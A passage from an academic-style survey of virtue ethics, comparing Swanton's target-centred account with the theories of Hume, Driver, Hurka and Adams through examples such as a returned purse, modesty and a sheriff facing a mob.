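| Basis | Threats to something of value, to someone's status or to a personal bond, and the fear they cause | Benefits that others could enjoy through what one does |
| Mode | Defending what is under threat | Promoting another person's good |
| Target | To control fear and handle danger | To share in ways that really benefit people |

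Consequentialists ask mainly how much good people bring about, and Swanton thinks this leaves out most of the ways we can respond well to things. Someone who loves paintings appreciates them and need not increase their number. A just person respects rules and other people's standing. A good friend promotes her friend's good, but she also respects, appreciates and loves her friend, so one virtue can have several modes of response.

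Swanton defines a virtue as a disposition to respond to the things in its field "in an excellent or good enough way". She included "good enough", she explained in 2001, because the world may be full of evil, catastrophe, need and conflict, so that nobody can respond excellently to everything. A review of her 2003 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two more reasons why moral demands are limited. People have limited strength, and self-love is itself a proper response, because each person is among the things that deserve concern. A generous woman can therefore keep some evenings for herself, but she could not put her own health and comfort first and care little about anything else, since that would neglect the other demands on her. Swanton gives no general rule for where "good enough" begins, so someone who wanted an excuse could set the level low.

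Swanton's later book, *Target centred virtue ethics* (2021), rejects both Foot's theory of natural goodness and Hursthouse's account of right action. According to the philosopher Christian Miller, who reviewed the book, she holds that a trait is a virtue because of its targets, aims or point, not because its possessor flourishes. On this view, a woman who drowns while saving a child has done what courage is for. In the slave-owning society that posed a problem for Hursthouse's theory, justice remains a virtue even if every just person suffers for it. Swanton also thinks that someone who wants to be virtuous should care first about hitting the targets and second about her own character, which answers the charge that virtue ethics is self-absorbed.

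Swanton has not always tied what makes a trait a virtue so closely to what the virtue aims at. In 2001 she took the target of modesty to be avoiding things such as boasting and talking too much about oneself, but she said modesty is a virtue because it expresses the self-love of a person who does not need to compare herself with others. On that view, we can know what a virtue aims at without yet knowing why it is a virtue.

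### Hitting the target

Swanton bases her account of action on Aristotle's distinction between doing a just act and acting justly. On her account, an act is virtuous in some respect, for example generous, if and only if it hits the target of that virtue. A person without the virtue can hit the target, and a virtuous person can miss it through ignorance or bad luck. Brunozzi and Brys point out that this at first seems a real alternative to the other accounts, because whether the act is virtuous does not depend even partly on anything virtuous about the agent.

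A virtue's target is sometimes in the outside world. When Australian prime minister Paul Keating put his arm round the Queen's waist to guide her, many people called the act disrespectful without asking what he meant by it. Other targets are inside the agent. Determination aims at sustained effort, so someone can hit its target and still fail at the task. Whether an act hits the target can also depend on context. After a disaster, a large gift may be generous even if the donor grumbles, but a present given grudgingly to a friend may not be.

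Swanton gives the example of an aid worker who saves lives for years and comes home depressed, resentful and unable to love anyone. At first we call her acts benevolent because they meet a desperate need. Swanton thinks that if the worker keeps helping compulsively, the context has changed and benevolence has a richer target, which her acts miss, so they are wrong. It seems more natural to say that she ought to rest, and few people would call it wrong for her to save another life in this state.

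### Finishing the task or caring for the child

An act can hit the target of one virtue and miss that of another. Swanton holds that an act is right if and only if it is virtuous overall. "Virtuous overall" can mean that the act is the best possible or tied for best, that it is good enough, or merely that it is not vicious overall.

Suppose a translator has promised to deliver a long job on Monday. On Saturday her young son has a fever that isn't dangerous, and he wants her with him. Determination gives her a reason to work, and love gives her a reason to sit with him. She has at least four options.

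| What she does | Best | Good enough | Not overall vicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees an extra day with the client, looks after her son and works while he sleeps | Right | Right | Right |
| Looks after him all weekend and delivers two days late, with an apology | Not right | Right | Right |
| Works all weekend while a neighbour he likes looks after him | Not right | Probably not right | Right |
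| Works all weekend and leaves him alone upstairs | Not right | Not right | Not right |

The judgements about the middle two rows are open to dispute, but the example shows how much depends on the choice of version. If a right act has to be the best one, a mother who chooses the second option has not acted rightly, which sounds like an undeserved reproach. Swanton preferred this version in 2001 but softened it by separating being right from deserving praise and by calling acts that are neither best nor vicious "all right". The weakest version is too lenient. It asks only whether the mother has avoided vice, so it makes the third option right although she shows her sick child little love. Swanton rejected this version because she wants to explain rightness by virtue.

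In 2021 Swanton moved to the middle version, on which an act is right if it hits the targets of the relevant virtues to a sufficient extent, even if it doesn't hit all of them. Someone who lies to a Nazi at the door to protect the people hiding in her house can act rightly even though she is not being honest.

Miller thinks that Swanton has said too little about wrong action. She denies that vices have targets and holds that an act is wrong when it is a serious enough failure to hit the target of a virtue. Miller borrows a case from Julia Driver, in which Roger refuses to give a kidney to his dying brother although the loss would not reduce Roger's own quality of life. Miller takes the refusal to be bad but not wrong, yet it is surely a serious failure of generosity. The case will not trouble readers who think that Roger does wrong, but Swanton does need to explain how serious a failure must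 be to make an act wrong.

### Who weighs the virtues?

Swanton also denies that a virtue always counts in favour of an act. In one of her examples, Tim is at a conference and longs to join a discussion of moral theory, but talks to a lonely stranger instead. The stranger could have done more to amuse himself, and Tim is always sacrificing his own interests and has resolved to stop. Swanton says that the kindness of the act here counts against it. A critic could say that the kindness still counts in its favour and that Tim's weakness outweighs it. The verdict on Tim would be the same either way, so the example doesn't settle whether a virtue can count against an act.

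Either way, somebody has to judge, and if the right verdict is whatever a wise person reaches, Swanton is back with the qualified-agent account. She says instead that words such as "kind" and "efficient" have public rules for their use, so judging an act is not a private matter of intuition. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also follows the philosopher Henry Richardson in thinking that many conflicts disappear when we describe our ends and circumstances more exactly, and that we should do this in dialogue with others. The translator's conflict looks severe if her ends are "finish the job" and "care for my son", but much milder once she asks whether the client needs the work on Monday.

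This does not resolve every conflict. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother in a Nazi camp has to choose which of her two children will live. Hursthouse would not call any act right in such a case. Swanton thinks Sophie's act may still be virtuous overall, because an act includes the way a person does it, and Sophie may choose as a good mother would. She adds that philosophers cannot tell by reflection alone how a good mother would behave there. Her account assesses how Sophie chooses but leaves open which child she should have chosen, and it may be right to do so.

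Swanton separates rightness from the wise person's verdict, which has the advantage of letting her say that wise people are sometimes mistaken. But she must then explain what they are mistaken about. Her answer has to be that they misjudge how far an act hits the virtues' targets and how much each target matters in the circumstances. She has said a good deal about the first and much less about the second.

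### Which targets are worth hitting?

Generosity aims at benefiting people, so it seems we must know what benefits them before we can say what generosity is. In 2021 Swanton listed four kinds of feature that virtues respond to: value, status, bonds and the good of an individual. Her reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if an act is right because it meets the demands of these features, its rightness does not ultimately rest on virtue.

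Miller raises a related difficulty, since he sees no reason why a vice should not also have a field, a mode and a target. A dishonest person could respond to unattended property by stealing it at the right time and with the right instruments, and so may respond excellently *as a thief*. To explain why honesty is a virtue and dishonesty is not, Swanton must say which targets are worth hitting, and we cannot work that out from the four-part description.

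Swanton's reply depends on her view that ethical facts are facts about the world, not about anyone's preferences, but are intelligible only to beings with suitable sensibilities. On this view, we could not draw up a neutral list of goods before we had any idea of virtue, so the targets of the virtues do not rest on an independent good. But a critic will ask which sensibilities are suitable. Kawall faced the same question about his comparison with colour when he tried to say why Schweitzer's responses count and Hitler's do not. Swanton also says that a virtue's proper field is determined by its point in the life of a good human being, which suggests that we need some idea of a good person after all.

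### The returned purse

The frightened man is much like the child who plays chess for candy, because he treats honesty only as a way to stay out of trouble. He obeys his community's laws out of a kind of cowardice, so MacIntyre can say both that he did nothing wrong and that he is not an honest man.

MacIntyre has more difficulty explaining why honesty requires the man to return the purse, because the man and the stranger share no practice such as chess or medicine. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre says that people also exercise the virtues outside practices, but many practices could survive under a code that let people keep purses lost by outsiders. His later view gives a better answer, since a woman who has lost her money far from home may be as dependent on others as a child or an invalid.

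For Swanton, the act hits the target of justice because the money goes back to its owner. Like Aristotle, she would deny that it is an act *from* justice. She allows that a just act can also be weak, and the man's fear may well make this one weak. But his fear does the stranger no harm, so the act is probably right on any of the three versions. If he had returned the purse to a friend with obvious resentment, his manner might count for more because the context would be more personal.

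Swanton can also condemn a man who is honest with his own people but robs outsiders, because he ignores a status that outsiders have and that justice must respect. The man would answer that outsiders have no such status among his people.

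## Hume, Driver, Hurka and Adams: doing good and loving the good

Swanton has to say which targets are worth hitting, and an obvious answer is those that do people good. A parent who wants her son to be helpful will probably explain why by talking about the people he will help. David Hume built a theory of virtue on explanations like this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Some modern philosophers also think that virtue depends on some good beyond the trait itself, but they disagree about how. Julia Driver holds that a virtue produces the good, while Thomas Hurka and Robert Adams hold that it is a way of caring about the good.

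### Useful or agreeable qualities

Hume holds that virtues are qualities of mind that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to other people. Justice is useful to others, and hard work is useful to oneself. Wit is agreeable to others, and cheerfulness is agreeable to oneself. Hume considers fasting, solitude and the other "monkish virtues" neither useful nor agreeable to anyone, so he counts them as vices.

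He explains our approval of these qualities by sympathy, the tendency to catch other people's feelings. Sympathy is stronger towards people close to us, so we may feel more affection for our own faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history. But we don't conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume says that we correct our feelings by taking a general point of view, setting aside our own interests and considering how a person affects those who deal with him. For Hume, a virtue is whatever quality of mind pleases someone who considers it from this point of view, and it pleases because it is useful or agreeable.

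This definition counts intelligence and a good memory as virtues, though most philosophers regard them as talents. Hume thought the dispute over which to call them was largely verbal. Driver agrees in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), pointing out that people often work hard at being clever or pleasant, just as they work at being compassionate. However, people blame a man for cruelty in a way they do not blame him for forgetting names, and neither Hume nor Driver quite explains that difference.

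Hume gives no formula for right action. He thinks we praise an act as a sign of the motive behind it, so we still think well of a man who tried to help and was prevented. He also writes that "virtue in rags is still virtue". We still admire a generous man in a dungeon, who can help nobody, because we imagine what generosity usually does.

### Traits that do more good than harm

Driver keeps Hume's idea that virtues are useful but drops his sympathetic spectator. She defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces more good than not in the actual world. She understands the good as social flourishing, and she counts a trait's effects in everyone who has it. Honesty can therefore be a virtue in a diplomat even if it makes her bad at her job, because of the good that other people's honesty produces.

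Hartman and Bronson, in *Consequentialism and Virtue*, take "systematically" to mean "on average". If only the total good mattered, wit might be a greater virtue than justice because people are witty more often than they are just. Driver ranks virtues by how much good they do, but a trait does not have to be the most beneficial one possible to be a virtue.

Driver's definition says nothing about motives. On her view, good intentions matter only because people who mean well usually do more good. She can therefore credit Huckleberry Finn with the virtue of sympathy when he fails to turn in Jim, the runaway slave, even though Huck believes he is doing wrong. Hartman and Bronson report experiments by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely in which people without philosophical training cared more about whether a trait produced good than about the intentions behind it. The experiments suggest that Driver's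 view is less eccentric than philosophers tend to think, but they show only what people consider important, and people could be neglecting something.

On Driver's account, a trait can stop being a virtue. She thinks chastity used to be one because unchaste women faced disaster, and that contraception and paternity tests have changed this. But much of the disaster came from how other people treated those women. If harsh treatment is enough to turn a trait into a virtue, a tyrant could make obedience a virtue by punishing everyone who lacked it. Hursthouse had a similar difficulty with slave-owning societies, where justice does not benefit the just, and Driver's is larger because she counts benefits to everybody.

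### Does modesty require ignorance?

Driver uses modesty to argue that some virtues need no wisdom. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A modest person underrates herself to some limited degree.
2. So she is ignorant of something about herself.
3. Modesty is a virtue.
4. So a person can have at least one virtue without seeing things as they are, and Aristotle was wrong to think that every virtue requires practical wisdom.

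Driver begins her chapter *The Virtues of Ignorance* (2001) with Sherlock Holmes, who tells Watson that he cannot count modesty as a virtue, because underrating oneself departs from the truth as much as boasting does. She agrees with him about what modesty is but still thinks it a virtue. She has some evidence for step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* notes that "I am modest" is an odd thing to say and that a theory of modesty must distinguish it from false modesty. Driver can explain both. A woman who knew that she was underrating herself would stop doing so, and a man who knows exactly how good he is and talks himself down is only pretending.

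Her other examples include forgiveness that forgets the wrong and the "blind charity" of Jane Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, who sees people's good qualities and misses their faults.

Step 1 is the weak point. Woodcock (1999) reviews Driver's exchange with the philosopher G. F. Schueler, who holds that a modest person may know her achievements well and not care whether they impress anybody. This seems right about a surgeon who is the best in the country at some operation. She needs to know that she is the best, or she may send her patients to somebody worse, but she can still be modest about it. Swanton's view of modesty, as the self-love of a person who doesn't need to compare herself with others, also fits the surgeon.

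*A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* disputes the step from 3 to 4. If the modest person lacks valuable knowledge, her ignorance is a fault and the trait should not count as a virtue. If she lacks only trivial knowledge, such as her exact rank among the tennis players at her club, she may still have all the wisdom Aristotle required. Driver can reject the first half of the dilemma by insisting that a trait's effects may make it a virtue even if it involves an intellectual fault. But she was using modesty to persuade people who did not already accept her theory, and they will not grant her that. Her definition of virtue does not depend on the modesty example, so it survives even if she is wrong about it.

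### Virtue by luck

If a trait's results make it a virtue, luck might determine whether it is one. Hartman and Bronson take several cases of this kind from the philosopher Ben Bradley. In one, Lucky is the only malicious man in his world, and his malice never does any harm, because he sneezes whenever he tries to insult somebody and birds fly in front of his bullets. On Driver's definition, his malice is not a vice. In another, nobody is ever in need, so helpfulness does no good and, on the same definition, is not a virtue.

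Driver answers that a virtue must produce good systematically, which excludes most flukes. She accepts that some luck will remain, since luck is part of life, and so of moral life. She also refuses to count what a trait would have done in other circumstances, because moral judgements serve a practical purpose and mere possibilities have little practical importance. This last reply is unconvincing, because anyone deciding whether to trust Lucky with a gun would want to know what will happen when the birds stop flying in front of it.

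Hartman (2015), in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, raises the further problem that on Driver's account a person could become worse just by moving, since a trait can be a virtue in one setting and a vice in another. Jane Bennet's blind charity makes her good company in rural England, but in Nazi Germany it would help her to overlook the crimes around her. It would become a vice as soon as she arrived, before she had overlooked anything, because the effects of other people's blind charity there also count.

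To fix this, Hartman also counts a trait's effects in nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have turned out. Lucky's malice does a lot of harm in those worlds, so it is a vice. This change also brings Driver's account closer to Hume's, in which the prisoner keeps his virtue because of the usual effects of generosity.

The remedy does not help with one of Driver's own examples. The Mutors are imaginary beings whose children live twice as long if somebody beats them severely at the age of 5.57 years. Some Mutors have an intense desire to beat children of exactly that age, purely because they enjoy it. Their trait reliably does much good, and no luck is involved, so Driver must call it a virtue. She admits that this sounds wrong, but suggests that our intuitions mislead us because good results and good intentions nearly always go together in human beings. She adds that parents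 who want a painless vaccination for their child don't mind if the best doctor works only for the money.

Hartman replies that the doctor's skill is valuable but that this does not make his motive a virtue. Driver herself draws a similar distinction. She imagines someone who smells so good that quarrels stop when he enters a room, and she denies that this is a moral virtue because it has nothing to do with his mind. But if only results matter, it is hard to see why a useful trait must be mental to count. Luke Russell, in *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007), would relax her definition so that a trait may be a virtue through either its results or its own intrinsic value. That would include well-meaning traits that do no good, but it would not exclude the beaters' trait, which still qualifies through its results.

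### The sheriff's choice

Driver judges an act by its own results and a trait by the results of the trait, so a virtue can occasionally lead to a wrong act. Hartman and Bronson illustrate this with a standard objection to consequentialism. A mob demands that a sheriff hand over an innocent vagrant, and will do even more harm if he refuses. On the usual consequentialist view, an act is right if no alternative would produce more good, so the sheriff ought to hand the man over. Most people find this appalling. Driver can explain their reaction. The sort of person who gives innocent people to mobs usually does a great deal of harm, so a sheriff with a good character would refuse.

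This explains the horror, but it still implies that the good sheriff acts wrongly. A consequentialist who dislikes that conclusion can define right acts by character. Copp and Sobel describe a "virtue consequentialism" on which a right act is one that would be in character for a person with beneficial traits. The sheriff is then right to refuse. This view has the form of Hursthouse's first premise, with a different account of what makes a trait a virtue. But anyone who values honesty and justice only for their results will wonder why the sheriff should act in character on an occasion when he knows the results will be worse.

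### Loving what is good

Hurka holds that virtue is good in itself but not basic. His theory, from *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), is recursive, meaning that it applies the same rule again to its own results. It begins with pleasure, knowledge and achievement as a provisional list of things that are good in themselves. The rule is that if something is good in itself, then loving it for itself is also good in itself. Hurka uses "loving" broadly to mean wanting a thing, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it.

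Suppose Ann is enjoying a concert. Her pleasure is good. Her brother Ben is glad that she is enjoying it, and by the rule his gladness is good too. Their mother is delighted that Ben is glad, so her delight is also good, and somebody else could take pleasure in that. Matching rules cover evils, so there are four basic cases.

| | Another person's pleasure (good) | Another person's pain (evil) |
|---|---|---|
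| Loving it for itself | Benevolence: good | Malice: evil |
| Hating it for itself | Envy: evil | Compassion: good |

On Hurka's account, virtues are attitudes to goods and evils that are good in themselves, and vices are attitudes that are evil in themselves. The Mutors' enjoyment of hurting children is therefore a vice, because it is love of an evil, however long the children live afterwards. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Hurka (2010) accepts that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure and evil as malice, with the evil usually outweighing the good.

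Hurka adds that ideal attitudes are proportional to how good or bad their objects are. Someone who can give either a small pleasure to one person or a pleasure ten times greater to another should want the second ten times as much. Small departures from this ideal only make a person less than perfect, but large ones are vices. A selfish man cares far more about his own mild pleasure than about other people's much greater pleasure. Feeling too little can also be a vice. If a soldier who helps to liberate a concentration camp is only as distressed as he would be by a friend's hangnail, he is right to be distressed but still callous.

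For Hurka, virtues are primarily attitudes, which may last only a moment. He also counts traits as virtues, but only as dispositions to have good attitudes, so one passing moment of compassion already has the value that makes compassion a virtue. Copp and Sobel object that a virtue such as honesty is a complex state of character, which also shapes how a person reasons. Hurka's account also departs from the view that a single good act is not enough to give someone a virtue. The two sides may partly be answering different questions, since a moment of compassion can be admirable in someone whom nobody would call a compassionate person.

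### Virtue as the lesser good

Hurka also holds that an attitude always has less value than its object. In an example from Um (2023), Julie's benevolence towards her friend Chan's pleasure is less good than the pleasure itself. Compassion for someone in agony is good, but less good than the agony is bad. If the compassion outweighed the agony, it could be worth letting a child break her leg so that her father could pity her.

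Hurka can use this comparison to explain what is wrong with self-indulgence about virtue. A man who visits the sick mainly to admire his own kindness cares more about his virtue, the lesser good, than about the welfare of the sick, the greater one, so his attitudes are out of proportion. Aristotle took the human good to be activity in accordance with virtue, and the Stoics called virtue the only good. On either view it is less clear why the man should not put virtue first.

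The principle compares one attitude with one object, so it leaves open whether the pity of a hundred neighbours could outweigh the child's broken leg. To rule that out, Hurka needs a further limit on the total value of their pity. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends a more general reply for the Aristotelians, that the value of virtue is different in kind from the value of pleasure and in some sense greater. On this view, pity and pain can't be added up on one scale, but its defenders then have to explain how one value can be greater than another without being on the same scale.

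Hurka connects right acts and virtuous motives through the good, and defines neither by the other. He compares them to smoking and drinking, which may go together because sociable people do both, although neither causes the other. For a consequentialist, a right act produces the most good, and a virtuous motive is love of the good. Someone with perfectly proportioned attitudes who knew all the relevant facts would always want the greater good more, and so would always act rightly. A woman who cares 30 per cent more about herself than about others will sometimes act wrongly. She will choose nine units of good for herself over ten for someone else, but she will give up seven units so that someone else can have ten.

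The same structure works with duties in place of results. W. D. Ross, whose account of the right act Van Zyl used, thought that lying and breaking promises are wrong in themselves unless something more important outweighs them. On this version, a virtuous person hates lying because it is wrong, and hates serious injury more because it is worse. In both versions a person can do the right thing from a bad motive. Hurka gives the example of a woman who repays a debt to a heroin addict because she hopes he will buy the drugs that kill him. Slote would call the repayment wrong, while Hurka can condemn her without saying she should have kept the money.

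### Excellence in being for the good

Adams agrees with Hurka that virtue is a good way of responding to other goods. Adams (2010), *A theory of virtue*, which summarizes his 2006 book of the same name, defines virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good". Being for something includes wanting it, enjoying it, standing up for it and acting on its behalf. The excellence must be more than usefulness, so the benefits of altruism are not enough to make it a virtue. Adams (2002), *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, says that a motive's usefulness does not by itself make it a credit to the person who has it. He and Driver disagree most directly on this point, and the Mutors example supports his view.

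Adams disagrees with Hurka about whether we should love goods in proportion to their value. Bradley's review of Adams's *A Theory of Virtue* describes a father, Jim, whose daughter Terry could have a life twice as good as the best life open to her sister Sandy. Hurka's principle seems to require Jim to want Terry's best life twice as much as Sandy's. Adams thinks a good father would want each equally. Bradley defends a version of the proportionality principle.

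1. Jim should want Terry to have a life worth 100 more than he wants her to have a life worth 50.
2. He should want a life worth 50 for Terry exactly as much as he wants one for Sandy.
3. So, if he is rational, he should want a life worth 100 for Terry more than he wants a life worth 50 for Sandy.

Someone whose preferences broke this pattern might pay for a series of swaps that left him where he began. The argument holds for preferences between outcomes, but Adams was writing about love, and a father can love two children equally while knowing that one outcome would contain more good than the other. Bradley also suggests that equality between the sisters may be a good in itself, which would justify Jim without giving up proportion.

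Adams gives no general rule for which ways of being for the good are excellent. He relies on judgement in each case, and Bradley objects that this produces a list of excellences, not a theory. Bradley thinks "excellence" would be a "Frankenstein" concept if courage were excellent for one reason and kindness for an unrelated one. Adams replies that Hurka's theory also starts from a list, in his case a list of goods. The reply is partly fair, but Hurka offers his list only as a placeholder.

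In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Adams, who is a Christian, argues that all excellent things are excellent because they resemble God. Like Zagzebski, he borrows from theories about words such as "water". Competent speakers know the role that "good" plays, for example that good things deserve love or admiration, but they may not know what goodness is. Adams identifies it with likeness to God, which a kind act, a fine proof and a beautiful landscape each have in some way, much as Plato thought that good things resemble the Form of the Good. He doesn't claim this of things that are merely useful, such as a can-opener.

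The proposal would give Adams the unity that Bradley wants, though the 2006 book does not rely on it. But a tyrant resembles God in having power over many people, so only some resemblances can count. Adams holds that our ethical judgement must partly control what we believe about God, which would help us say that God's love matters here and bare power does not. We would then be using our sense of what is excellent to choose the resemblances, so the likeness will seldom help settle whether a disputed trait is a virtue. This does not refute Adams, who separates what goodness is from how we recognise it.

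### Demands from people and from God

Adams does not try to explain right action by virtue, or virtue by right action. He thinks an act can be the best thing to do without being a duty, because a duty is something one *has* to do. In *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, Adams (1987) traces this "has to" to other people's demands. On his account, an obligation consists in someone actually requiring something of you within a relationship you have reason to value.

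Adams draws his evidence from guilt. Suppose you have wronged a friend and he stops speaking to you. If you later learn that the quarrel did him good on the whole, you will feel less guilty, but some guilt will remain. If he forgives you, you are released from it. Adams infers that guilt consists largely in a breach with someone, more than in the harm done. He also thinks only real demands can create obligations. He doubts that people care very much about what some ideal community *would* require of them, so he would be unimpressed by the virtuous adviser whom Copp and Sobel offered to Hursthouse.

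Actual communities, however, demand terrible things and fail to demand some good ones. Adams therefore includes God among those with whom we have relationships. On his view, an act is morally wrong if it is contrary to the commands of a supremely good and loving God. Some worry that God might have commanded cruelty. Adams explains God's goodness without using the idea of duty, so he can reply that a cruel god's commands would not create obligations. A reader who does not believe in God can accept much of what Adams writes about guilt and friendship, but is left with human demands and no higher standard to correct them.

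### Does goodness come before virtue?

Driver, Hurka and Adams all have theories of virtue, but by the usual definition none of them is a virtue ethicist. Driver reduces virtue to good results. Hurka, as Copp and Sobel point out, needs an account of what matters before he can say what virtue is, and he does not regard his own view as virtue ethics. Adams gives character a value of its own, but his account of duty does not depend on character. Virtue consequentialism comes closest to virtue ethics, since it explains right acts by good character, but it then explains good character by results. Faced with Watson's first dilemma, these philosophers explain virtue and accept that it is not basic.

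Hurka also thinks that virtue ethicists reverse the order of explanation. He sees virtue as a fitting response to other moral considerations, so virtue must be explained in terms of them. For example, benevolence is a virtue, and malice is not, because other people's happiness is good.

Kawall replies that there may be no goods of the kind Hurka starts with. He says of pleasure what he said of the tortured puppy's pain, that it has no moral standing until virtuous people respond to it. Following Watson, he argues that we can say that a benevolent person wants others to fare well for their own sakes, without adding that her concern is a virtue *because* their welfare is good. On Kawall's view, their welfare is good because virtuous people care about it.

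Kawall holds that one kind of goodness does not depend on what virtuous people think. For example, a healthy oak is good as an oak, and a flourishing woman may be living well as a human being. This leaves room to explain the virtues by flourishing, and then all other goodness by the virtues, without circularity.

Hurka could make the weaker claim that suffering makes disapproval appropriate, even if suffering has no separate property of badness. Kawall answers, as he did about cruelty, that upbringing and natural sympathy explain why we think so. But that explanation doesn't show that the belief is false, since we also learned arithmetic from our teachers and it is true.

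Kawall's reply shows that Hurka has assumed, rather than proved, that there are independent goods. But Hurka can better explain why benevolence and malice differ, since he can say that one is love of a good and the other is love of an evil. Kawall cannot say this, because on his view happiness is not good and suffering is not evil until virtuous people have responded to them, and he admits that he has not yet explained what makes a person virtuous. Hurka has no further explanation of why pleasure is good, but most people will find that easier to accept as a starting point.

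### The returned purse

Hume asks a similar question about what reason a man has to repay a loan. The reason cannot at first be that repayment is honest, since he thinks that an act gets its merit from some earlier motive. Self-interest often favors keeping the money, and love of mankind gives no reason to return it to a miser who will do nothing useful with it. Hume concludes that honesty depends on a convention. Everyone gains if people generally respect one another's property, and sympathy with these gains makes us approve of those who do. A "sensible knave" may then decide to support the practice in public and break it when no one is watching. Hume answers that an honest man would find this repugnant and lose his peace of mind, but he concedes that this answer will hardly satisfy the knave.

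Driver's verdict on the frightened man depends on how many witnesses there are. On a busy street, he and others like him may return nine purses for every one they keep, so the trait does more good than harm and seems to be a minor virtue. On a lonely road the ratio may be reversed, which would make the trait a vice. Driver can add that real honesty does better in both places and so ranks higher. Hartman's amendment helps a little, because on most busy streets there could easily have been nobody looking. The act itself is right on Driver's view as long as nothing else the man could have done would have been better.

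Hurka can directly fault the man for his attitudes. The man's desire to avoid disgrace is not wicked, but he cares a great deal about his own embarrassment and apparently nothing about a stranger's loss. That is selfish, and his indifference is a vice even though he did the right thing. The passer-by who returned the purse after a struggle wanted the money too much, but Hurka would say that his aversion to dishonesty was good in itself, even if he never felt it again.

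For Adams, the frightened man does not show excellence in being for the good, because he acts only for himself. His duty to return the purse is harder to explain. The woman has not asked for it back, because she doesn't know she dropped it. Adams allows that a settled expectation can count as a demand, and most communities expect people to return what they find. But a man who is honest at home and robs outsiders may live among people who don't expect him to treat outsiders honestly. Adams can say that this man has part of the virtue of honesty, because he thinks virtues have separate parts and a person may have some without the others. To show that the man also owes the outsiders their money, Adams has to appeal to God, who values them and has forbidden the theft.
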